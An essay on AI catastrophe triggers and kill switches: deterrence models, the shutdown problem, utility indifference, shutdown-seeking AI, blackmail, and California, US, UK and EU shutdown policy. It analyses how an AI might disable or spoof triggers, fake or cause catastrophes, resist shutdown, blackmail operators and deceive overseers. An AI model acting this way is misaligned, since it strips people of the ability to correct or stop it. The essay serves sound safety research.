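Small tests may miss rare faults. If 50 of 1,000 servers ignore the halt command, a random test of 60 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only ten ignore it, the chance falls to about 46 per cent. Testing a different 60 each week would cover all 1,000 in 17 weeks.

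Erasure is harder to test because a successful test on the real weights would destroy them. The operator can erase a dummy file of the same size on the same kind of storage, then ask a specialist to try to recover it. This test would not reveal a forgotten backup of the real model, so someone also has to search for copies.

Testing each part separately is not enough, since Starship's detonators worked and the rocket still held together. Operators should, at least occasionally, run a simulated catastrophe through the sensors and the decision computer and let it actually halt one site. The equipment must then leave test mode automatically, because if a technician had to switch it back and forgot, the trigger would not fire in the next real catastrophe.

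Operators also need to practice restarting. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the blackout report recommends regular tests of black starts, in which a grid restarts without outside power. An AI operator should check for circular dependencies, such as a restart procedure stored on a system that the AI runs.

### Who may restart the AI

The trigger should not reset automatically when its sensors return to normal. Under a 30-day rule, a sudden catastrophe drops out of the count after a month even if nobody has dealt with its cause, so an automatic reset would restart an AI that might have killed a million people. Gruetzemacher recommends quick-reset circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate, sustained measures against an AI that is working against people. An automatic trigger often won't be able to distinguish between these cases, so people should decide when to restart the AI.

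The people needed to restart the system may have died in the disaster. Suppose a restart needs five of nine key holders, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that at least five survive is then only 50 per cent. If fewer than five survive and there is no other way to restart the system, the shutdown is permanent, even if it was designed to be reversible.

The operator could let any three holders restart the AI after 30 days. The chance that enough holders survive would then rise to 91 per cent. The operator could also name deputies in other countries or give a court the power to appoint new holders. But each arrangement gives an impostor another way to restart the AI. A delay and a public announcement before any restart would give other survivors time to object.

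Even an authorised restart should happen in stages. The holders could first run one copy without network access or credentials, while investigators compare its behaviour with the records from before the halt.

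## How an AI would respond to the trigger

Chinese investors who knew about the circuit breaker in January 2016 probably sold earlier because of it. An AI that knows about a catastrophe trigger may also change its behaviour. It might spare people to avoid setting off the trigger, dismantle the trigger before harming them, or, if its goals favour shutdown, try to set it off. In what follows, an AI "wants" an outcome if it tends to choose actions that it expects to bring about that outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

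### Deterrence

The argument for deterrence is that an AI that needs to keep running will not kill the people whose deaths would stop it. It depends on four premises:

- The AI values its continued operation, or something it can achieve only by continuing to operate.
- It knows that the trigger exists.
- It believes that the trigger would work.
- It cannot remove the trigger first.

A simple model shows how much the third premise requires. Let a successful takeover, in which the AI kills people and keeps running, be worth 1 to the AI, let coexistence with people be worth c, and let being shut down by the trigger be worth 0. If the AI believes the trigger would stop it with probability q, an attack is worth 1 − q on average, so the AI prefers coexistence only if q is greater than 1 − c. If coexistence is worth 30 per cent as much as a successful takeover, the AI must believe the trigger has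 a more than 70 per cent chance of working.

The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent figure, which is an assumption. *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation*, an online essay, argues that a very powerful AI could keep everyone alive and happy using few resources compared with, say, sending a fleet of probes into space. If so, coexistence might be worth 99 per cent as much to the AI as a takeover, and a 2 per cent chance of the trigger working would be enough to make coexistence the better choice. But if people would keep the AI from most of what it wants, coexistence might be worth only 1 per cent as much, and the AI would have to be 99 per cent sure that the trigger would work.

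False trips weaken deterrence because an AI that expects to be destroyed by mistake has less to gain from behaving well. The three-sensor system with 5 per cent shared false alarms has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false trip in a century. If the AI expected a 40 per cent chance that a false trip would erase it before it had achieved anything, coexistence would be worth 0.18, and the AI would need to be 82 per cent sure that the trigger worked to be deterred.

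The next table keeps coexistence at 0.3 and changes the other assumptions.

| Situation | Value of an attack to the AI | Belief in the trigger needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 − q | Over 70% |
| The AI has a 10% chance of disabling the trigger first | 1 − 0.9q | Over 78% |
| A copy beyond the trigger's reach could achieve 20% of what a takeover would | 1 − 0.8q | Over 87.5% |
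| Such a copy could achieve 50% | 1 − 0.5q | No belief is strong enough |
| The AI values a fired trigger as much as a takeover | 1 | No belief is strong enough |

A slow trigger, like a copy of the AI elsewhere, leaves the AI with a reason to attack. If it could achieve half of what it wanted in the weeks before the sensors detected the deaths, it would attack even if it were certain that the trigger would then stop it.

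The second row assumes that the AI attacks without knowing whether it has disabled the trigger. If it can check, it can attack only once the trigger is disabled and otherwise go on behaving well, so even a small chance of disabling it makes an attempt worthwhile unless the attempt risks punishment. To be deterred from an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, the AI would have to expect more than a 23 per cent chance that people would catch it and shut it down for good. An alarm on the trigger's own equipment may therefore deter the AI more than another sensor that detects deaths.

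Nuclear strategists have studied a similar problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used to retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation, the attacker must gain at least (1 − π)D ÷ π, ignoring a fixed cost. At a 10 per cent chance, the gain must be at least nine times the damage, but at 50 per cent it only has to equal the damage. Nuclear states keep this chance low by hiding missiles in submarines, whereas shutdown equipment in three known data centres is much easier to find.

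*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents another model, which leaves out retaliation. In it, an AI can seize control from people at some loss to itself, always succeeds, and is then safe from shutdown forever. A catastrophe trigger is meant to keep shutdown possible after the AI seizes control. In the model, a higher chance of ordinary shutdown gives the AI more reason to seize control, because doing so removes that risk. An operator who often threatens to switch the AI off could therefore weaken the trigger's deterrent effect.

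An imaginary threat could still deter an AI that believes it. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes teaching AIs that they may live in a simulation, and that harming humanity could end it. According to the paper, the strength of the deterrent depends on how likely the AI thinks this is, and an AI might discount a small chance of a large loss. One advantage over a physical trigger is that the threat gives the AI no added reason to resist ordinary shutdown, because switching off one AI would not end the simulation. But an AI can inspect a physical trigger, while it may never find evidence of a simulation.

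*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence would work on a powerful AI outside human control. Such an AI might not weigh threats as people do, and it could copy itself and secure its own computers. The point about copies is strong, as the table shows, but it is harder to assess how the AI would respond to threats. An AI capable of taking over would have to consider the consequences of its plans, but people might not know which consequences it cared about.

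### The shutdown problem

An operator could try to design the AI so that the first premise holds. *More thoughts on the human AGI war*, another online essay, suggests giving an AI a strong preference for self-preservation and then using dead man's switches to threaten it with destruction. But an AI with that preference would also have a reason to disable the trigger and every ordinary kill switch.

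Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this conflict in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Their example is an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should stop when somebody presses the button, but it should not prevent or cause the press. It should also make sure that any AI it builds obeys the button. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. Designing such an AI is known as the shutdown problem.

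It is difficult because the AI compares two futures and will usually prefer one of them. For example, an AI might expect to achieve 10 units of its normal goal if nobody presses the button. The chance of a press is 50 per cent, and the AI can give up 1 unit to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. The table shows the average value of each choice.

| Value the AI gives to shutdown | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
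|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An AI that values shutdown too little has an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that values it too much has an incentive to get the button pressed. The AI leaves the button alone only when it values shutting down and continuing to run about equally. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both incentive results. They also warned that an AI that valued shutdown highly but could not reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would press it.

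*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) showed that agents meeting some fairly mild conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even at the expense of their other goals. The difficulty therefore does not depend on one particular way of describing the AI's goals. Thornley also found that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button, so an AI with plans lasting decades could spend years finding a way around a catastrophe trigger.

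Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results do not show that an AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. An AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once people ask it to, just as a dog that wants to eat something disgusting from the pavement drops it when told. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad accepts that some current models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, but considers this weak evidence of how an AI would act in a catastrophe, because the tests involved no serious harm and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance.

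His objection is less reassuring for an automatic trigger, because nobody asks the AI to stop. The AI could treat the trigger's firing as evidence that something had gone badly wrong, but it would have a reason to act on that evidence only if it cared about people, and in that case it would not need a threat to keep it from killing them.

### Utility indifference

One response to the shutdown problem is to design the AI to value the two futures equally, as in the middle row of the table. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI could defeat this precaution by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome, so that the AI would not care whether the explosives went off.

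The adjustment compensates the AI for the value it would lose in an explosion. If the AI expects 100 units of value from running and 5 from an explosion, it receives 95 extra units when an explosion happens. If the value it expects from running later rises to 200, the compensation rises to 195. The AI therefore never gains by changing the chance of an explosion, so it has no reason to spend effort on the detonator.

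Making an AI indifferent to shutdown also removes deterrence, because an AI that loses nothing when it stops has no reason to spare people in order to keep running. Armstrong accepted this because he wanted the explosives to be able to destroy an AI that turned against people, which required the AI to leave them alone. Indifference could therefore suit a trigger meant to limit a catastrophe, but a trigger meant to deter the AI from causing one would not work.

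Soares and colleagues also found that the compensation makes the AI plan as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to keep its shutdown system working. If it writes software for heavy machinery and a version that ignores the button is slightly cheaper, it will choose that version. For the same reason, an indifferent AI would not bother to repair a broken catastrophe trigger.

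More seriously, the AI may cause its own shutdown when things go badly. In one example, the AI gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the AI can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10. The compensation for a press matches that value, so the AI gets 10 either way and therefore builds the arm.

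An AI with a catastrophe trigger could set it off by arranging for something to kill people, or appear to, whenever its plans failed. Soares and colleagues mention a related danger, that an AI without access to its shutdown button might commit itself to destructive acts in the event of bad luck so that people would stop it. They thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might solve this problem, but considered an AI's neglect of its shutdown equipment harder to fix. The LessWrong wiki entry *Utility indifference* credits Armstrong with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem but says it did not succeed.

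A more recent approach is to train an AI to be neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad describes experiments in which researchers trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button lengthened the game. The agents learned to choose more or less randomly between short and long games, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, since an agent would still choose the short game about half the time even if the long one offered far more coins. An AI trained this way would have little reason to disable a catastrophe trigger, but the trigger would also do little to deter it.

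### The off-switch game

An AI can also have a positive reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what a person wants, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

For example, the robot might estimate a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 6 on average. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacked.

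The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is already certain about the plan, or if the person's decision has nothing to do with the plan's value. If somebody stopped the robot at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. They also point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

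A catastrophe trigger is partly like the sensible person, because its firing is related to real harm, and partly like the lightning, because most of its trips would be false. In the three-sensor system with 5 per cent shared false alarms, only about 16 per cent would be real. The trigger also acts after the deaths, whereas the person in the game decides before the robot carries out its plan. A robot that shared the operator's aims would keep the trigger if the harm it averted outweighed the harm false trips caused, and the operator should apply the same test. The robot might therefore accept a trigger that paused it but object to one that erased it.

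The robot could still misjudge its own risk of causing harm. If it were sure that it would never harm anyone, it would regard every halt as a mistake and might disable the trigger with good intentions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a similar game. The AI should neither block a shutdown that ought to happen nor cause one that ought not to, and its uncertainty is part of the solution.

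### AIs that want to shut down

Soares and colleagues regarded an AI that wanted to shut down as a failure. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes deliberately building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles between the AI and shutdown, then remove them once it had done useful work. If they feared that it might learn to hack, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI would have to earn access unless it could break the lock, in which case it would use that skill to shut itself down.

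Goldstein and Robinson think the goal of shutting down is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A shutdown goal also gives the AI less reason to go to extremes. An AI told to make 1,000 paperclips might go on making and recounting them forever, in case it had made a mistake, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

Conitzer develops a similar idea with two goals. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal, if it fails at that, is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes and communicates with people through a restricted interface, such as text messages. Developers make the outer sandbox as hard to escape as they can, but deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability can get out. A simple, fast and reliable off button sits between the two. An AI too weak to escape the inner sandbox works on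 its secondary goal, while a dangerous one gets out and presses the button.

The inner sandbox needs a way out for each dangerous ability. Conitzer suggests a public website that opens the sandbox after a single visit, so that an AI that gained unrestricted web access could shut down at once. For the ability to manipulate people, developers could set puzzles about human thinking that are easier than manipulating anyone.

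Conitzer raises many objections to his own proposal. An AI whose only goal was to press the button might press it without shutting down, then take over resources to make sure the button had worked. An AI whose only goal was to shut down might do so by "blowing up the world". He therefore suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. That AI might still delay while it prepared, create other AIs to check that it had shut down, or help similar AIs shut down in the hope that they would do the same for it. Training might also give it a different goal from the one its developers intended.

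Developers could also undermine the method by restarting the AI with a stronger inner sandbox after it shut itself down. Competing companies might keep doing this until an AI did something dangerous instead of shutting down. Society might also come to depend on an AI that solved one of the puzzles years later and switched itself off. To reduce this risk, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI will solve either immediately or never. He is less worried that the AI would waste time trying to escape, because developers could probably make it give up after a short while.

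Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, because a safe shutdown would always come first. The proof assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, there is a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that developers will test an AI with abilities between the two before building anything stronger, that this AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button, and that the developers will then stop building stronger AIs. He calls these assumptions rather strong. The last may be the least realistic, since a company would have to stop just after learning that its AI is more capable than it thought.

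### When mass death is the off switch

Combining this kind of goal with a catastrophe trigger would be dangerous. If the AI wants to shut down, and a million deaths will shut it down, then it has a reason to kill a million people or make the sensors report that it has. Goldstein and Robinson raise a version of Conitzer's worry about blowing up the world. They note that an AI with a bomb might destroy itself along with much of the population. It might even try to destroy the whole world if it thought of all its copies as itself. A catastrophe trigger would make the deaths a means of shutting down rather than a side effect.

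An AI that cared only about shutting down would choose the method most likely to work. If it had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the off button, a 20 per cent chance of faking a catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of causing one, it would fake one. This would cause a needless outage, but nobody would die. If the operator then improved the sensors so that a fake had only a 2 per cent chance of working, the AI would cause a real catastrophe instead. Better sensors, which help in almost every other case, could therefore make this AI more dangerous. With a proof-of-life trigger, the AI would need to kill far fewer people, because the deaths of five of the nine signers would be enough to shut it down.

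The off button should prevent this if it is always the easiest way to stop. The danger arises when the AI cannot escape the inner sandbox but can still affect the world, perhaps by persuading people through its text interface. Conitzer would say that the inner sandbox was then too strong, but he admits that developers may get some of these judgements wrong.

The same danger could arise by accident. Goldstein and Robinson cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that an AI trained with consistently negative rewards would seek shutdown, because shutdown would end those rewards. An operator might therefore unintentionally create an AI that wanted to shut down, and would have no reason to give it an easy way to turn itself off.

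An AI trained to seek shutdown would have less reason to cause a catastrophe if its goal were specifically to press the shutdown button, because a halt by the trigger would not satisfy that goal. A trigger that only paused the AI would also help if the AI wanted a permanent end. But investigators might erase a paused model that seemed to have killed a million people, and the AI could predict this. The safest choice is not to put a catastrophe trigger on an AI trained to seek shutdown.

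### Blackmail

Anyone who can fire the trigger can threaten to fire it. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI*, an online essay about ordinary kill switches, argues that this is an advantage because people with credible safety concerns could use the threat to make a company address them, and the United States and China might each hold a switch for the other's leading laboratories. But a holder could also use the threat to demand money or secrets.

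The size of the ransom depends on whether the trigger causes an erasure or a pause. If a needless erasure costs $10 billion and a needless pause $100 million, as assumed earlier, an operator who saw a 10 per cent chance that a blackmailer would carry out the threat might pay up to $1 billion to prevent an erasure, but only $10 million to prevent a pause. Requiring several people to act together would also make blackmail harder, unless the blackmailer could fake a catastrophe.

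A blackmailer might also threaten to shut down the AI. If the AI valued its continued operation enough for deterrence to work, it might steal data or sabotage a rival to avoid being shut down. In the simple model, it would accept any demand that reduced its payoff by less than the 0.3 it expected from coexistence. Repeated demands would also make coexistence less attractive. If the value of coexistence fell to 0.1, the AI would have to be 90 per cent sure, rather than 70 per cent, that the trigger worked before it preferred coexistence to an attack.

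The AI could also be the blackmailer. People can often answer an AI's threats by switching it off, but if the AI wants to be shut down, this would give it what it demands. It might also cause harm to show that it was serious. The operator could promise to shut it down after any credible threat. The AI would then have no need for violence, but it could get out of its work whenever it liked by making a threat.

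### Whether to keep the trigger secret

A trigger cannot deter an AI that doesn't know about it. *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation* therefore proposes telling the AI about the paper's "stochastic dead man's switch". The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could hardly have deterred American leaders, though it may have reassured Soviet ones.

Hiding a trigger or a sensor makes it harder for an AI to disable. This is a good reason for secrecy if the trigger is meant to limit a catastrophe or to stop an AI that has lost its overseers, because neither purpose depends on what the AI believes about the trigger. Secrecy is also useful if the AI might want to shut down, because telling it about the trigger would show it another way to do so.

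However, secrets about AI safety are difficult to keep from AIs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that developers train AIs on the practices they use to detect malicious behaviour, and on public discussions of how to counter it. It calls for stronger operational security. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* accepts that some secrets may be possible but argues that a strategy should not depend on them.

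The operator could announce that the trigger exists but hide its design. The AI might then suspect a bluff. If it thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the trigger was real, and a 90 per cent chance that a real one would work, it would put the chance of a working trigger at 45 per cent, below the 70 per cent needed for deterrence. Publishing the full design would remove the suspicion, but deterrence would still fail if the AI found weaknesses that lowered its estimate to 60 per cent.

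As with secret sensors, an independent inspector might help, in this case by confirming that the trigger exists. If that raised the AI's belief that the trigger was real to 85 per cent, its overall estimate would be about 77 per cent, which is enough to deter it. But the AI would have to trust the inspector, and it would know that an operator who wanted to deter it had a strong reason to arrange a favourable report.

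## Comparison with ordinary kill switches

An ordinary kill switch avoids many of these problems because a person decides when to use it. It has no death threshold for an AI to stay under, and killing people does not automatically set it off. By the end of 2026, AI companies could stop models on their own servers, and politicians in the United States and Britain were debating whether governments should be able to make them do so.

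### Controls that companies already have

A company can easily stop an AI if it controls the computers the AI runs on. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks that local stops could have been enough for the incidents so far, but that stopping an AI worldwide would be almost impossible. OpenAI's Control Room is a local switch.

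Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. This is similar to the chip licences described earlier, but with a much shorter time limit. A year has 525,600 minutes, so even if only one message in a million went missing, each chip would stop by mistake about once every two years.

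On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for an agent's operation, with real-time monitoring of higher-risk activity. It also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by blocking its network access and its communication with the model. Many organisations run agents on somebody else's model, and they can block these connections without the model developer's help. The NCSC warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards, and plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

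Some companies would rather cut off one agent than stop everything. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a general shutdown could do more damage than the incident. He recommends identifying the credentials and network paths each agent can use, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. He also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's models from reaching real systems during badly configured tests. That is probably true, but a kill switch is meant to stop an incident already in progress, and it can still be useful for that.

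### Stopping an AI from outside

Someone who does not control the servers could try putting a stop message where the AI will read it, such as on a website. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure whether this works. The revised version covers Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and an "uncensored" Qwen variant without the usual safety training.

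The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for security weaknesses. They placed a stop message on the second page each agent visited. An agent could refuse the task before reaching the message, stop as soon as it read the message, stop after doing part of the task, or carry on to the end.

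The main score leaves out agents that refused before they reached the message, because the message could not have affected them. If 40 of 100 agents refused early and another 30 stopped when they read the message, the score would be 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent.

Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of message, including a legal warning and a text that a program had developed by trial and error. None stopped agents dependably, and the results depended partly on chance and varied greatly between models. In a separate set of 250 harmless tasks, every kind of message disrupted some of the agents. Lee and colleagues therefore present KILLBENCH as a way to measure the problem and don't claim to have solved it.

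A stop message would probably work less well outside the benchmark, where some agents would never see it. If half the agents read the message and 60 per cent of those obeyed, only 30 per cent would stop. In the operator's own data centres, a catastrophe trigger can cut the power without the AI's cooperation. But if it had to broadcast a stop message to copies in unknown places, it would miss some of them and also disrupt harmless agents.

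### Powers to order a shutdown

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them for anything risky.

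Newsom returned to the idea after the Hugging Face breach. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, he gave officials until 16 November to assess several changes to state law, including a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it worked. The order did not require any company to install one.

The officials' report went further and recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this power alongside mandatory safety standards and independent testing. Companies would act first, and the state would step in if they refused, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

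According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before issuing an order. The proposal could therefore allow earlier action than the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an official to find that an incident has already occurred. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. A company would have to obey at once but could ask a court to suspend the order.

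Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says independent testers would regularly check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

California had not turned these recommendations into law by early December 2026. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to pursue the plan. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk than Congress overriding it.

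The US Congress has two proposals called the AI Emergency Button Act. Senators blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro. Kean argued that people must stay in control of complex AI systems. ITPro expected that any such bill could take months to reach the president for signature.

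In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government refused because it thought Britain could not simply turn AI off, and because blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* on 14 September that ministers had rejected calls for a kill switch, and by November TechRadar described the proposal as gone. The government's argument is strong for models that run abroad but weaker for a dangerous model in a British data centre, where cutting the power could stop that copy even if others kept running.

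The EU AI Act already requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. TechRadar points out that Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, has no such requirement. Developers of these models must assess risks, protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents.

### The two mechanisms compared

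The table compares a kill switch under human control with a catastrophe trigger that acts without human review.

| | Ordinary kill switch | Catastrophe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A company or official, during the incident | The people who write the trigger condition, in advance |
| Evidence needed | Enough to convince that person and meet any legal standard | Sensor readings or missing signals that meet the condition |
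| Speed | Seconds to carry out, but minutes to months to notice the problem and decide | Almost immediate once the readings meet the condition, but they may take weeks to do so |
| False trips | People can reject a false alarm, but may also overreact | Probably common compared with correct trips, because catastrophes are rare |
| Exposure to spoofing | Forged orders and false reports to the decision-maker | Forged or blocked readings, and stolen signing keys |
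| Dependence on living operators | Needs somebody alive, informed, willing and authorised | Needs nobody when it fires, but needs people to maintain it |
| Accountability | A named person or body can explain the decision | Responsibility may be split between the condition's authors, the sensor owners and the installer |
| Ease of testing | Drills can test both the equipment and the decision | Drills can test the equipment, but nobody can stage a real mass death |

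The person operating an ordinary kill switch can act on evidence that nobody thought to write into a trigger condition, such as a call from a worried engineer. They can therefore stop an AI that is seizing control but not killing anyone, which a trigger that counts deaths would miss. But the AI might also persuade them that nothing is wrong. Persuasion would not stop a trigger that counts deaths from firing, although the AI could still falsify the trigger's sensor readings.

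Most of the delay with a kill switch comes before anyone knows to use it. In the recitals of his September order, Newsom wrote that AI agents had worked to hack other companies and that some had gone "undetected for months". A faster switch would not have helped during those months. According to CalMatters, California's report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

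People can also shut systems down needlessly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if people used it too aggressively or without clear standards. But a person can choose a milder response when the evidence is weak, and reverse it after a phone call. A catastrophe trigger can do this only if its designers have specified the milder response and the conditions for using it.

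An attacker can spoof either an ordinary kill switch or an automatic trigger. With a kill switch, people can check a suspicious shutdown order with its supposed sender. An automatic trigger can make a similar check by comparing readings from several sensors, but this fails if the attacker has spoofed enough of them to control the result.

After a human-ordered shutdown, investigators can ask the person who ordered it what they knew. Under California's proposal, the state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. The operator of a catastrophe trigger could adopt the same rule and name in advance one person responsible for the condition and its thresholds. Otherwise, after a false trip, the company could blame the sensor owners, who could blame the people who chose the threshold.

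Independent inspectors can test both ordinary kill switches and catastrophe triggers, but they may be reluctant to report failures. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep working with them. California's report suggests that state officials could assign the auditors. This would help with both mechanisms, but even an honest inspector cannot confirm that a trigger's sensors would detect a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

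Unlike an ordinary kill switch, a catastrophe trigger can shut a system down when nobody is left to make the decision. Its main drawback is that it has to detect this situation without human help, and if it gets it wrong, nobody may be available to correct it.

### The case for stopping the AI earlier

Someone with a limited budget might do better to improve human-ordered shutdown. Suppose an AI's actions cause a death toll that doubles every three days, and the deaths stop when the AI is shut down. If officials notice at 1,000 deaths and take five days to act, the AI will have killed about 3,200 people. An automatic trigger set at a million deaths would act about 25 days after the officials, even with perfect sensors.

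RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends more research on containment and better protection of model weights. Both would support earlier action, and both would also help a catastrophe trigger, since it cannot stop stolen copies that run elsewhere.

How much an automatic trigger adds depends on how often people would fail to shut the AI down themselves. Suppose they would stop a dangerous AI in time to prevent all the harm in 90 per cent of cases. The trigger can then help only in the other 10 per cent. If it works in half of those and averts half the harm when it does, it averts 2.5 per cent of the total. Raising the success rate of human-ordered shutdown to 92.5 per cent would do as much. But if people would succeed in only half of all cases, the same trigger would avert 12.5 per cent of the harm.

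These figures treat every case as equally harmful. They understate the trigger's value if the cases where people fail are the worst ones, which seems likely when the AI has killed its overseers. But an AI that can do that may also be able to defeat the sensors, so the trigger may work in far fewer than half of those cases.

Supporters of a catastrophe trigger can argue that the people who would operate an ordinary kill switch may be slow, deceived, unwilling or dead. Slowness is the weakest of these reasons if the trigger waits for deaths, because such a trigger is slow too. A tripwire would work better against agents that hack computers undetected for months.

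The risk that an AI will deceive its overseers is a stronger reason to prefer an automatic trigger to an ordinary kill switch, although the AI might also fool the trigger's sensors. For example, an AI that kept a city's lights on during a catastrophe could defeat a check by an official as easily as one by a satellite that monitors the lights.

People may also be unwilling to use a switch that works. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned" with using one, because a shutdown costs them money and gives competitors an advantage. California addresses this by letting the state order the shutdown when a company refuses, but officials may hesitate too. An automatic trigger avoids this hesitation, but a company can still refuse to install it or quietly switch it off.

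If everyone with the authority to stop the AI is dead, a better kill switch cannot help. Governments can make this less likely by giving the authority to several offices far apart. If five offices could each order a halt, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, at least one would survive 97 per cent of the time. But an AI trying to keep running would target all five, so their chances of survival would not be independent. Each extra office would also give a blackmailer or an impostor another way to halt the AI.

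### A staged design for the three data centres

The operator can combine both approaches by using mild actions for weak evidence and severe ones for strong evidence. The following design illustrates this, but nobody has built or tested it, and its failure rates are based on figures assumed in earlier examples.

The operator still requires signatures from five of the nine signers by noon each day. Each data centre has its own controller, which the AI cannot alter, so no stop command has to cross a border. Staff can also use an ordinary kill switch without waiting for a missed signature or a sensor reading.

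| What happens | What the controllers do | Main failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One renewal fails | Throttle the AI to a tenth of its normal speed and alert staff | The AI can still send a short, dangerous instruction |
| The next day's renewal also fails | Pause the AI, keeping its weights and working memory | Stolen keys or automatic signing can keep the renewals going after the signers have died |
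| The signers stay silent, and two of three independent sensor systems indicate mass death | Revoke the AI's credentials and cut the power | Copies elsewhere keep running |

If all nine signers died, the AI would run for up to 48 more hours, throttled during the second day, and then pause. No sensor would have to detect a death, so the AI could not keep running by quietly poisoning only the signers.

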